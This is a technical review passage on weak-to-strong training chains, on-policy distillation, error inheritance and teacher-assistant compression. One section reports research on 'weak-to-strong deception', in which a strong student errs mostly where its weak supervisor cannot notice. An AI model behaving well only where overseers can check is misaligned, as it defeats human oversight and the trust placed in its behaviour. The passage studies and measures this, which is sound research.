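The overall h rises from 0.63 to 0.78, although all the students are equally good at resisting any given type of mistake. Mistakes that are hard to copy disappear early, so the easily copied ones make up half of A's mistakes but three-quarters of D's. An experimenter who measured h at the first step and assumed it would stay the same would expect D to have an error of 17.1% instead of 22.8%.

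Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, measured how thoroughly students copy one systematic mistake. They fine-tuned teacher models to end a list of eight items after the seventh in about a fifth of their outputs. The students almost never did this at first, but after ordinary fine-tuning on the teachers' outputs, they ended 19% to 23% of their lists early, about as often as the teachers. The teachers were larger than the students, the reverse of weak-to-strong training, and larger students might copy the mistake somewhat less.

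How much a student copies also depends on the training objective. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token. Li and colleagues compared two versions, which measure the difference between the models' predictions in opposite directions. The forward version trains the student towards the tokens the teacher would choose. The reverse version changes a token's score in proportion to the probability the student already gives it, so it has little effect on tokens the student almost never chooses. If the teacher makes a mistake 20% of the time and the student 0.07% of the time, the push towards the mistake starts out about 50 times weaker in the reverse version. After 42 training steps, the forward version had raised the rate of shortened lists by 13 to 23 points, while the reverse version had raised it by less than 0.05 points.

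However, the reverse version may only delay the mistake. When training lasted five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students acquired it. Qwen3 students that already made the mistake in at least 0.11% of their answers also reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps. In a chain of related models, a student may well start with traces of its supervisor's mistakes, and then the reverse version would offer little protection. The inherited mistake did not show when the Qwen3 students always chose their most likely next token, as in many standard tests, so Li and colleagues recommend checking randomly sampled answers too.

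### When a student corrects its labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give conditions for pseudolabel correction, in which a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes. Their argument depends on neighbours, examples that a good model should treat alike, such as a film review and its paraphrases. If a mislabelled review has many correctly labelled neighbours, a student that treats similar reviews alike cannot copy the mistake without getting some of the neighbours wrong. Fitting the correct labels therefore makes the student less likely to learn the incorrect one.

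They express the strength of this effect as a number c, called expansion. If c is 0.8, then any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled examples has neighbours among the mislabelled ones, and the share of mislabelled examples it reaches is at least 0.8 times the group's share of the correctly labelled ones. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and under some further conditions,

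student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the supervisor's error rate within one class and d is how often the student disagrees with the weak labels. If α and d are both 20%, a c of 0.8 limits the student's error to 16%, so it must beat its supervisor. With a c of 0.4 the limit is 28%, which guarantees no improvement.

They tested this on film reviews with a very crude supervisor, a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible" and negative if it occurs less often. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representation of the text. The student's figures below are the worst of five runs.

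| Reviews that contain the words | Expansion | Rule's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. It disagreed with the rule on 12% of negative reviews and 29% of positive ones. With these rates, the formulas above give an h of about 0.14 and a g of 0.03 for negative reviews, and an h of about 0.6 and a g of 0.23 for positive ones. These are rough estimates because the worst figures may come from different runs, but they suggest that new mistakes were almost as common as repeated ones on positive reviews.

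One step of the chain therefore concentrated the mistakes in positive reviews. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, positive reviews would account for 75% of the rule's mistakes and about 90% of the student's. A second student would learn from labels much more consistently biased against positive reviews.

The theory covers a single step, but it suggests another reason why h could rise at the next one. Suppose B gives neighbouring reviews the same label. When B mislabels a positive review, it also mislabels all of that review's positive neighbours, so none of them has a correct label to steer C away from the mistake. If C uses the same measure of similarity between reviews, the expansion of B's labels is zero, and the argument that explained B's improvement does not show that C will improve. C needs a better measure of similarity than B, which a larger pretrained model may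 have.

### Limits on repeated improvement

In linear models, a chain can gain little from repetition alone. Li and Cai consider students that fit their labels as closely as a fixed set of features allows. They don't analyze chains, but their formula can be applied to one in which each model has all the features of the one before it, plus some more. C can then represent every prediction that B makes, so with unlimited data it reproduces B exactly, and D reproduces C. Any improvement therefore happens when B learns from A. If A was built in the same way from a subset of B's features, even that step gains nothing.

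Later steps can help only if something stops the students from fitting their labels perfectly. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyzes students trained by gradient descent on high-dimensional linear problems. These students learn some directions in the data and leave others almost untouched. They filter out part of their teacher's error, but to match the teacher they also discard any part of the correct answer that it cannot represent, even though they could have learned that part from correct labels.

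Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, use this loss of information to derive a limit on how much a student can improve. A random feature network has two layers. The first is random and fixed, and only the second is trained. A weak teacher is a network with few units. When the loss is scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1, a student's loss is at least three-quarters of the square of its teacher's. If the teacher's loss is 0.1, the student's is at least 0.0075.

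Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the final loss of a chain of any length is at least a quarter of the square of the first teacher's loss. If the first teacher's loss is 0.1, the chain cannot get below 0.0025, which is only three times lower than the limit for a single step. Applying the single-step limit separately at each step would instead allow the loss to fall from 0.1 to about 0.01, then to 0.0001, and so on.

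The simplest case in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) helps explain how a student's loss can be the square of its teacher's. The target is a single pattern, and the teacher is the best possible fit for its features. If the teacher's loss is 0.1, its labels consist of 0.9 times the correct pattern plus some errors in other directions. A student that filtered out all those errors would still learn only 0.9 of the pattern, and the missing 0.1 gives a squared error of 0.01. A second student could filter out errors that the first had kept, but it could not restore the missing part of the pattern, because it also starts from zero and learns from labels that lack that part.

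They show that a student can achieve this squared improvement, assuming the random features behave like Gaussian ones. The teacher needs enough units to learn the pattern, and the student must stop training before it copies too many of the teacher's errors. In a chain, the student at every step would need to stop early in this way. When the target combines several patterns, they can require different stopping times, which may make the improvement smaller.

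These limits apply to squared loss and to students that start with no knowledge of the task, so they do not carry over directly to fine-tuned language models, which may have already learned in pretraining what the labels lack. But they show that a chain needs a source of information other than repeated filtering. In a weak-to-strong chain, that source is the extra knowledge each larger model gained in pretraining.

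### Repeated self-training on changing data

The best-known theory of how errors change over many rounds of training is about gradual self-training. A classifier first learns from correctly labelled examples. It then labels slightly different data, trains on those labels, and repeats the process as the data drift further from the original. The model stays the same size throughout.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested the method by classifying students as male or female in American high school portraits from 1905 to 1973. A model trained on photographs up to 1935 was 98% accurate on that period but only 75% accurate on the newest photographs. Self-training directly on the newest photographs raised this to 77%, while self-training forward through the intermediate years raised it to 84%.

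They also derived a limit on how fast the loss can grow. For linear classifiers, and with enough unlabeled data,

loss after T steps ≤ βᵀ⁺¹ × starting loss, where β = 2 / (1 − ρR)

Here ρ is how far the data shift at each step, and 1/R is the margin the classifier tries to keep between the examples and its decision boundary. Since β is greater than 2, the limit more than doubles with every step. With a starting loss of 1%, it exceeds 60% after five steps and is soon too high to be useful.

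Kumar and colleagues show that the exponential growth can actually occur by constructing a case in which the loss doubles every two steps, even with unlimited unlabeled data. In that case, a starting loss of 1% reaches at least 16% after ten steps. The error model above cannot produce such growth with a fixed g, since each step then adds at most g to the error. Errors multiply only if wrong labels cause further mistakes on examples that had correct labels. This could also happen in a chain of growing models, so measuring g at each step is safer than assuming it stays constant.

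In a more favourable case, where each class follows a simple bell-shaped distribution and the first classifier is nearly optimal, they show that gradual self-training can stay optimal throughout. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, remove the exponential factor more generally. They make milder assumptions about the loss and the way the data shift, and obtain

final error ≤ starting error + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

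where Δ is the average shift per step, n is the number of unlabeled examples per step, and the O and Õ terms leave out constants and minor factors. The steps now add to the error instead of multiplying it. This does not contradict the doubling example. An error that grows from 1% to 2% and then to 4% still satisfies a limit that allows several points per step.

More steps can also help. He, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Gradual Domain Adaptation* that mistakes accumulate with each step, but each step also lets the method use more data, so there is a best number of steps.

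Neither limit predicts whether a chain of growing models will improve. According to Wang and colleagues, when the data do not change and examples are unlimited, the new classifier is exactly as accurate as the old one. That result is reasonable for a model that learns from its own labels, but a weak-to-strong chain is useful only if each student does better than its supervisor. The theory would be more relevant to a chain that moves to harder questions at every step, because the data would then change too.

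### When a strong model relabels its own data

When a model in a chain is the same size as the one before it, the step is self-training. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tested this with Qwen-1.5 models on eight tasks, including mathematics, planning and science questions. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels, used it to relabel the same examples, and trained a second copy of the strong model on the new labels. They paired weak supervisors of 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters with the next larger model in each case.

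In the first round, the student corrected more of its supervisor's mistakes than it added. In the second, it added more than it corrected, and the second copy ended up worse than the first even though it learned from the strong model's labels, which were more accurate than the weak model's.

This can happen under the error model. Suppose 30% of the weak labels are wrong, h is 0.6 and g is 0.05. The first student then has an error of 21.5%. A second copy of the same model will easily repeat most of the first copy's mistakes. If h rises to 0.95 and g stays the same, the second copy has an error of about 24%, even though it learned from better labels than the first copy did.

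Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. The first student already got some questions wrong that its supervisor had labelled correctly, apparently because its existing predictions outweighed the labels. Training on the student's own answers reinforces those predictions and removes the variety that the weak model's labels provided. But the experiment also reused examples, so it can't separate the two effects, and the decline might have been smaller with new examples.

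Combining the weak model's labels with the strong model's gave better results than the strong model's labels alone, but no better than the weak labels alone. Burns and colleagues' self-training term combined the two more successfully on language tasks. One difference is that their student updated its predictions throughout training, whereas the relabelled examples kept the first copy's mistakes.

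## Choosing the intermediate models

Anyone building a chain has to decide how many intermediate models to use, how large each should be, and which version of each should supervise the next model. The highest-scoring version makes the fewest mistakes, but it may not be the best teacher. In eight chains built in 2026, intermediate models that scored much higher than the first supervisor were slightly worse teachers.

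### Eight chains on mathematics problems

Bao, Li and colleagues describe these chains in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and first fine-tuned all five on general instructions so they could answer in a chat format. They then trained the smallest by reinforcement learning on 14,800 mathematics problems with known answers. After this training, it solved 39.8% of 6,300 test problems. Every later model in a chain learned mathematics only from the model before it.

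The students learned by on-policy distillation, with the supervisor scoring each token of the student's own answer:

reward = log(supervisor's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 30% and the supervisor gives it 60%, the reward is about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the supervisor gives it 15% instead, the reward is about −0.69. The supervisor only scores the student's attempt, which may be easier for a small model than solving the problem itself.

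Three of the eight chains used an alternative reward. Like the method of Park and colleagues, it uses only the change in the supervisor's token probabilities from its training. A penalty also keeps the student close to its starting point.

The longest chains went through all five sizes. Others skipped some, for instance going from 0.5 to 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows each student's best test score. The scores before distillation are approximate, calculated from the published gains.

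| Student | Before distillation | Direct from 0.5B expert | Chain | Direct, alternative reward | Full chain, alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53% | 61.4% | 60.4% | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| 7B | 61% | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 14B | 73% | 77.7% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Every chain did worse than direct transfer from the 0.5-billion-parameter expert, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. The choice of reward mattered more than whether transfer was chained or direct. With direct transfer, the alternative reward added 2.2 to 3.9 points.

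The differences between chains and direct transfer are small, and each comes from a single training run. With 6,300 test problems, each score has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of problems alone, and repeated training would add variation. All eight chains also start from the same expert, so their results are not independent. The results are better evidence that chaining brought no large benefit here than that it does harm.

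Bao and colleagues also used the test problems to choose each intermediate model, always taking the highest-scoring version. A user without the correct answers could not do this. This selection should favour the chains, since they benefit from it at every step, unless the highest-scoring version is not the best teacher.

### When a higher score doesn't help

The first step of the chain gives reason to doubt that a more accurate model is a better supervisor. After learning from the expert, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 53.0% of the problems, 13 points more than the expert. Yet the 3-billion-parameter student reached only 60.4% when it learned from this model, compared with 61.4% when it learned from the expert.

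The models' starting scores may explain why. Reinforcement learning had raised the smallest model's score by roughly 23 points. Distillation then raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by about 14 points, from 39% to 53%. The rest of that score came from abilities the model already had, and the next student, with 3 billion parameters, had more of these. It already solved about 53% of the problems before distillation. Further up the chain, too, no intermediate model scored noticeably higher than its student had at the start.

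Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found a similar difference between a supervisor's score and its value as a teacher. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student separately with each of two 7-billion-parameter supervisors. One supervisor had the same training as the student, and the other had further reinforcement learning on top of that. The student improved only a little with the first supervisor. With the second, it improved much more and closed a larger share of the gap between its score and the supervisor's.

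In another experiment, the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model already improved by reinforcement learning. It lost all of its gains when trained on the outputs of its own earlier version, and fell to almost the same level when the supervisor was a 7-billion-parameter model that scored slightly higher than the student. The larger supervisor had not been through reinforcement learning, so distillation pulled the student back towards the way both models had originally answered.

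Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that a supervisor needs abilities that the student didn't acquire in its own training. Researchers disagree about whether on-policy distillation can pass on such abilities. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes evidence on both sides. Qwen3's developers found that distillation increased the share of mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not. Other researchers found that the original model catches up with the distilled one if it gets enough attempts, so distillation may mostly make existing abilities easier to use. If so, a larger student would need little more than the first expert's supervision, and an intermediate model would add little.

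Bao and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on a theory of what small models leave out. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analyze models with limited room for features, the internal patterns a model uses to solve tasks. In their simplest case, a feature's usefulness is how often its task occurs multiplied by how much the feature reduces error on that task. A model with room for 100 features keeps the 100 most useful ones, so common tasks crowd out rare or complex ones. Similarly, when they added new tasks to the training data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

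According to Bao and colleagues, each step of a chain might create a bottleneck of this kind. The intermediate model would learn only some of the features that the expert acquired through reinforcement learning, and the next student could learn only from those. Every intermediate model is larger than the one before it, so limited capacity alone can't explain the loss. The features would have to get lost in training, perhaps because they compete with features that the larger model already uses. Neither group tested this on a chain.

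### A formula for the student's error

Bao and colleagues also tried to predict how well a student would do from the size of both models and the supervisor's score. They ran direct transfer for all 25 combinations of the five sizes, with a separate reinforcement-learning expert at each size. For the standard reward, and supervisors no larger than the student, they fitted

student's error = 0.97 × S^−0.30 × T^0.27 × (supervisor's error)^0.95

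Here S and T are the sizes of the student and the supervisor in billions of parameters, and the student's error is the lowest it reaches during training. The student's error is almost proportional to the supervisor's. Doubling the student's size reduces the student's error by about 19%, but doubling the supervisor's size without improving its score increases the student's error by about 20%. So when two supervisors have the same score, the smaller one should be the better teacher.

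A larger intermediate model is therefore worth using only if it is accurate enough to make up for its size. The second column below lists the score at which, according to the formula, an intermediate model would teach as well as the 0.5-billion-parameter expert.

| Supervisor | Score needed | Score as intermediate model | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.8% | 53.0% | 63.6% |
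| 3B | 63.6% | 60.4% | 73.6% |
| 7B | 71.3% | 70.0–71.3% | about 81% |

The intermediate models fell short of the required score or barely reached it, whereas experts of the same size easily exceeded it. However, Bao and colleagues included the chain results when fitting the formula, so this agreement is not independent evidence. They needed the chain results because larger experts always scored higher. Size and error were almost perfectly correlated among the experts, so fitting the formula to the experts alone could not separate the two effects.

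In one independent test, the 3-billion-parameter expert from an early stage of its reinforcement learning, when it scored 66.0%, supervised a 7-billion-parameter student. The student reached 73.8%. The same student reached 77.5% with the fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter expert, which scored only 63.6%. The formula predicted 74.1% and 77.1%, respectively. Formulas that used only the supervisor's size or only its score ranked the two supervisors in the wrong order.

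But the larger supervisor had also gone through the training problems only once, while the smaller one had gone through them ten times. The student may have benefited from the smaller supervisor's extra training rather than its size.

The same question arises in research on pretraining. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained models simultaneously on ordinary text and on a supervisor's next-token predictions. Three of their supervisors predicted text similar to their training data about equally well. The table shows how much each supervisor improved a 1.7-billion-parameter student compared with training on the text alone.

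| Supervisor | Supervisor's training data | Gain on unfamiliar kinds of text | Gain on benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 300 billion tokens | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8B | 50 billion tokens | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| 8B | 30 billion tokens | 5.4% | 4.3% |

The smallest supervisor helped most with unfamiliar text, but it had also been trained on ten times as much text as the largest. On benchmark questions, the smallest and largest were equally helpful. It may therefore be safer to choose intermediate models by how much relevant training they have had than by how small they are.

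### Smaller gaps in direct transfer

Other experiments seem to support small steps. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), the supervisor is a small chat model trained on preferences between answers. The method generates answers by favouring tokens that became more likely during that training. The student first imitates these answers, then trains to prefer them to its own. With a 3-billion-parameter supervisor, the average win rate of Qwen2.5-7B against reference models rose from 35.2% to 52.7%. Imitating the same supervisor's ordinary answers raised it only to 35.9%.

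The gains were larger when the supervisor and student were closer in size. A 7-billion-parameter student improved much more with a supervisor of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion parameters. But each experiment had only one step from supervisor to student, and each supervisor had its own preference training, based on a reward model's ratings. A supervisor closer in size to the student was therefore also a better model with its own source of good labels.

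Bao and colleagues saw the same thing with reinforcement-learning experts. Their 7-billion-parameter student reached 72.7% with the smallest expert, 77.5% with the 1.5-billion-parameter expert and 80.3% with the 3-billion-parameter expert. The improvement disappeared when the supervisor closer in size to the student had learned from a weaker model instead of from correct answers. So even if small gaps help in direct transfer, that doesn't show that a chain will help, because an intermediate model lacks the training that made those closer supervisors better.

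If correct answers are available, using them to train a larger expert is likely to be a better use of effort than building a chain. In these experiments, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 6 points higher with direct transfer from the 1.5-billion-parameter expert than with the best chain. Training the student by reinforcement learning gave an even higher score. Without correct answers, the choice is between direct transfer and a chain.

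### Intermediate models and deception

A chain can also change which questions the final student gets wrong. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues ask whether a strong student might behave well only where its weak supervisor can tell good answers from bad ones. They call this weak-to-strong deception.

Their students learned to prefer harmless answers from a weak model's labels. In one version, the students also learned to prefer helpful answers from human labels. The two goals sometimes conflict, so adding the second makes a student get some harmlessness questions wrong that it would otherwise get right. The deception score measures how many of these new mistakes the supervisor would be unable to notice:

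deception score = new mistakes on questions that only the strong model knows / all new mistakes

A model counts as knowing the answer to a question if a copy trained on correct labels assigns at least 75% probability to the right answer. If the second goal causes 100 new mistakes, and 40 of them are on questions the strong model knows the answer to and the weak one doesn't, the score is 0.4.

When the weak labels were probabilities, nearly all deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the smallest GPT-2 supervisor. Scores rose as the student became stronger or the supervisor weaker. Yang and colleagues then tried chains with one intermediate model between a weak supervisor and Mistral-7B. The intermediate models improved accuracy and consistently lowered the deception score, but much of the problem remained.

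The likely reason is that the intermediate model can correctly label some questions that the first supervisor can't answer. The calculation always used the first supervisor's knowledge, so the score did not fall merely because a more knowledgeable model replaced it in the formula.

It is less clear whether the score measures deception. In one published example, a user asks how to steal electricity. The student gave the harmless answer a probability of 53% without the second goal and 30% with it. The example counts as deception because the strong model trained on correct labels gave that answer 99%, while the weak supervisor gave it only 43%. But the student barely preferred the harmless answer even without the second goal. A second goal may have the most influence on questions where the weak labels taught the student least.

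Yang and colleagues argue that the share of questions only the strong model could reliably answer does not fully explain the score, because the score rose faster than that share as the student got stronger. They also found that training only on correct labels in which the supervisor was confident did not lower the score. However, those labels leave out the questions the supervisor can't reliably answer, so the student would still have learned least about those questions.

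The chain experiment is limited because Yang and colleagues ran each configuration once and added the second goal only in the last step. The final student also trained on different questions in the two methods, which could explain some of the difference in results. In direct transfer, it trained on a separate set labelled by the weak supervisor. In the chain, it trained on the weak supervisor's original training questions, relabelled by the intermediate model.

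### Why the chains may have given different results

Chaining through intermediate models improved on direct transfer in Yang and colleagues' experiments and in OpenAI's chess experiments, but not in Bao and colleagues'. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the mixed results.

Whether an intermediate model helps may depend partly on how well direct transfer already works. When Yang and colleagues trained students on preferences from the two smallest GPT-2 supervisors, the students were less accurate than their supervisors. Direct transfer from the smallest supervisors also worked poorly on OpenAI's chess puzzles. By contrast, Bao and colleagues' students beat the expert's score by 22 to 38 points with direct transfer, which left less for an intermediate model to improve. But poor direct transfer doesn't guarantee that chaining will help. OpenAI's reward models also recovered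 little of the gap between weak and strong performance, and chaining didn't improve them.

Another difference is which model writes the training answers. Bao and colleagues also tried fine-tuning students on answers written by the smallest expert before starting on-policy distillation. A single pass through these answers brought every student down to about the expert's score, a drop of 32 points for the 14-billion-parameter student. Distillation never made up for this, and the best scores of the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter students were 6.6, 15.7 and 19.4 points lower than with on-policy distillation alone.

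Training only on the supervisor's written answers was less than a point worse than on-policy distillation when the two models were the same size, but 28.4 points worse when the largest student learned from the smallest expert. Small steps between models might therefore help more when students imitate written answers than when they use on-policy distillation. But if each student ends up close to its supervisor's score, the chain would produce little improvement. Bao and colleagues did not build a chain of students trained on written answers, so this remains untested.

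The models' families may matter too. Bao and colleagues used a single family, while Yang and colleagues combined GPT-2, OPT and Mistral models. Goel and colleagues found that students improved more when their mistakes were less like their supervisor's, so a student might gain more from an intermediate model of another family. Filtering may also matter, since it increased the benefit of chaining for the largest student in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess experiment. No experiment has compared chaining with direct transfer while varying only one of these conditions.

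### Comparing candidates before a full run

Since a candidate's score is an unreliable guide, the experimenter can let each candidate briefly supervise the next student and see how fast the student improves. Bao and colleagues found that the student's score at first rises almost linearly with how far its predictions have moved from their starting point, measured as the square root of the average KL divergence per token. A steeper line means the student gains more for the same amount of change.

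These early slopes put the supervisors in the right order. The table shows the results for the 14-billion-parameter student with the standard reward.

| Expert | Early slope | Student's largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.175 | 5.1 points |
| 1.5B | 0.327 | 9.3 points |
| 3B | 0.417 | 10.6 points |
| 7B | 0.424 | 12.1 points |

The order was also right for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter students with smaller experts. But all these supervisors had been trained with reinforcement learning, and ranking them by score alone would have given the same order. A more useful test would compare an expert with a higher-scoring intermediate model, as in the chains. Measuring the slope also requires some problems with known answers.

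One way to check a supervisor without correct answers is to compare its most likely next tokens with the student's while the student writes. Li, Zuo and colleagues gave one student two 4-billion-parameter supervisors with broadly similar scores. The student learned more from the supervisor whose likely tokens overlapped more with its own at the start. This check can rule out a poorly matched supervisor, but a large overlap does not mean that the student can learn anything new from it.

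The experimenter also has to decide how long to train each intermediate model. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students larger than their supervisors outperformed them only when the amount of training data was limited. With enough data, the students' loss rose again until it matched the supervisor's. Most of Bao and colleagues' chain students also peaked early, then levelled off or got worse. In their direct runs, the supervisor's reward kept rising while the student's test score fell, so the experimenter can't use the reward to decide when to stop.

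## Testing both methods on the same set of models

The closest comparison between a pool and a chain comes from model compression, where a large network trains a small one (the student) that can run on a phone. Researchers have trained the same student either through a chain of intermediate networks or on a pool of several networks at once.

### Teacher assistants in sequence and together

In compression, the student usually learns from the teacher and the correct labels at the same time:

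loss = (1 − λ) × loss on the correct labels + λ × difference from the teacher's probabilities

The setting λ determines how much the teacher counts.

A more accurate teacher can produce a less accurate student. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier with two convolutional layers to imitate teachers with 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers. Larger teachers were more accurate, but the student's accuracy rose and then fell as teacher size increased. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the small student cannot copy what a very large teacher computes, and that the large teacher's near-certain answers give the student little information about which classes resemble each other.

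Their remedy is a teacher assistant, a network of intermediate size. The teacher trains the assistant, which then trains the student. With several assistants, each network learns only from the one before it.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the two-layer student scored 41.1% without a teacher, 44.6% with the ten-layer teacher and 44.9% with a four-layer assistant in between. The assistant added 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on ImageNet. They write that an assistant of any size helped, but the CIFAR-100 student scored 44.3% with an eight-layer assistant, slightly less than with no assistant. Each figure is the best test accuracy from 120 trials with different settings, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

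Son, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants*, argue that a sequence of assistants suffers from an "error avalanche", in which each assistant passes the mistakes it has learned to the next, which adds its own. They instead have every network learn from all the larger ones. The eight-layer assistant learns from the teacher, the six-layer assistant learns from the teacher and the eight-layer assistant, and so on down to the student, which learns from all of them. The table shows the student's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

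| Assistants between 10 and 2 layers | In sequence | All together |
|---|---|---|
| One (6 layers) | 44.6% | 45.9% |
| Three (8, 6 and 4 layers) | 45.1% | 48.9% |
| Seven (9 down to 3 layers) | 44.1% | 49.6% |

Increasing the number of assistants from three to seven made the sequence perform worse, but the student that learned from all of them kept improving. With three assistants, that student also improved from 48.9% to 50.2% when Son and colleagues randomly dropped each of its four teachers a quarter of the time. They think this helps prevent overfitting to a complicated mixture of teachers.

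The evidence for an avalanche is less clear. Son and colleagues found that the mistakes of neighbouring networks overlapped more in the sequence, but small networks may fail on the same difficult images without copying each other. In the sequence with three assistants, the eight- and six-layer assistants were more accurate than the ten-layer teacher, at 56.8% and 57.5% against 56.2%. Accuracy fell only at four layers, so the networks' shrinking size may explain part of the fall.

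The study's winning method uses a pool inside a chain. The study also tested an ordinary pool, in which networks with 10, 8, 6 and 4 layers trained independently and then taught the student together. This pool scored 43.3%, compared with 45.1% for a chain through the same sizes.

The chain's higher score is not clear evidence that it works better, because Son and colleagues ran the pool themselves but took the chain's score from the earlier paper. Direct training from the ten-layer teacher scored 44.6% in the earlier paper and 42.6% in theirs. Compared with direct training in the same paper, the pool gained 0.7 points and the chain 0.6. The pool inside a chain gained over 6 points, far more than the difference between the two papers could explain.

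### Why compression may be a poor guide

Every network in these experiments also learned from correct labels, which helps explain how an assistant could outperform its teacher. In the basic weak-to-strong chain, only A learns from correct labels, so B, C and D have nothing to correct any errors passed down to them.

The order of strength is also reversed, since compression starts with the best model and a weak-to-strong chain starts with the weakest, A. Learning from all earlier models keeps the first model's labels in use at every step. Those are the best labels in compression but the worst in a weak-to-strong chain.

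In a side experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues, assistants that had learned from the teacher taught the student better than assistants of the same size that had learned only from the data. But in weak-to-strong training on mathematics problems, *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* found no benefit from intermediate models that had learned from a weaker model. Every chain peaked slightly below direct transfer from the smallest model, which had trained on correct answers.

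The theory of teacher assistants has a similar limitation. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models*, extend an argument by Mirzadeh and colleagues to chains of any length. Leaving out the first teacher's own error, their limit is

student's extra error ≤ Σᵢ O(Cᵢ / n^ρᵢ) + Σᵢ εᵢ

Each step i adds two terms to the limit. Cᵢ is the capacity of the model being trained, n is the number of examples, and ρᵢ is how quickly the model learns from its teacher as examples increase. The last term, εᵢ, is how far the model would fall short of its teacher even with unlimited examples.

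A chain therefore needs short steps that are much easier than the single long one. The proof assumes that a model learns at least as quickly on every short step as on the long one, and that the shortfalls εᵢ of the short steps add up to no more than the shortfall of the long step. The second assumption is strong, because if shortfalls behaved like distances, the short steps' total would be at least as large as the long step's shortfall. The limit also treats each step as a possible loss, so it can't explain how a student beats its supervisor, which is the purpose of a weak-to-strong chain.

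Chaining helped in an experiment that compressed GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, into a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Training the small model directly gave a score of 23.3 for overlap with reference answers. Chaining through two intermediate sizes, which required training three models, gave 26.0, compared with 27.9 for the original model.

### Combining a pool and a chain

No published weak-to-strong study appears to have tested a pool and a chain on the same graded supervisors. Jeon and colleagues ran chains as a baseline for their pools, but the pools combined peers rather than the successive models of a chain. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested agreement between two supervisors only on multiple-choice questions and a chain only on chess.

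*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* proposes using both methods, in two phases. In the first phase, people supervise models with the help of ensembles and AI assistants. In the second, the strongest model aligned so far takes over from the people as supervisor and trains a stronger model, which then replaces it. The tasks should become harder each round to match the models. The experiments cover only the first phase.

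One of those experiments shows what a pool of small models might contribute to a chain. It trained copies of a GPT-2 model on different random samples of SciQ questions, then used their combined labels to train larger GPT-2 models. The table shows accuracy.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 small | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
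| 17 GPT-2 small | 68.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| One GPT-2 medium | 69.4% | | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| 7 GPT-2 medium | 71.4% | | 72.7% | 73.8% |

The pool of 17 small models was almost as accurate as a single medium model, but GPT-2 XL scored nearly 5 points lower when it learned from the pool than when it learned from the medium model. Pooling probably removed the mistakes that varied between copies and left the ones that all small models make. The medium model also had the advantage of being trained on correct labels. A combined design would instead use the medium model trained by the pool, which scored 67.8%, to label data for GPT-2 large, but nobody has reported that step.

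There are two ways to form a pool at every step of a chain. One is to copy Son and colleagues and have each model learn from all earlier ones, so that A and B label data for C, and A, B and C label data for D. This has a drawback when B learned from A. Suppose A is right 60% of the time, and B repeats 70% of A's mistakes and gets 5% of A's correct labels wrong, which makes B 69% accurate. On yes-or-no questions, the results are as follows:

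| | Share of questions | How often B is right |
|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 85% | 67% |
| A and B disagree | 15% | 80% |

B is more reliable when it disagrees with A than when it agrees, because in most disagreements B has corrected A. Averaging the two models' labels would give C less confident labels where B is most reliable. If A and B had the same accuracies but independent errors, B would instead be right 77% of the time when they agreed and 60% when they disagreed. Any method that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy can therefore fail on successive models from one chain.

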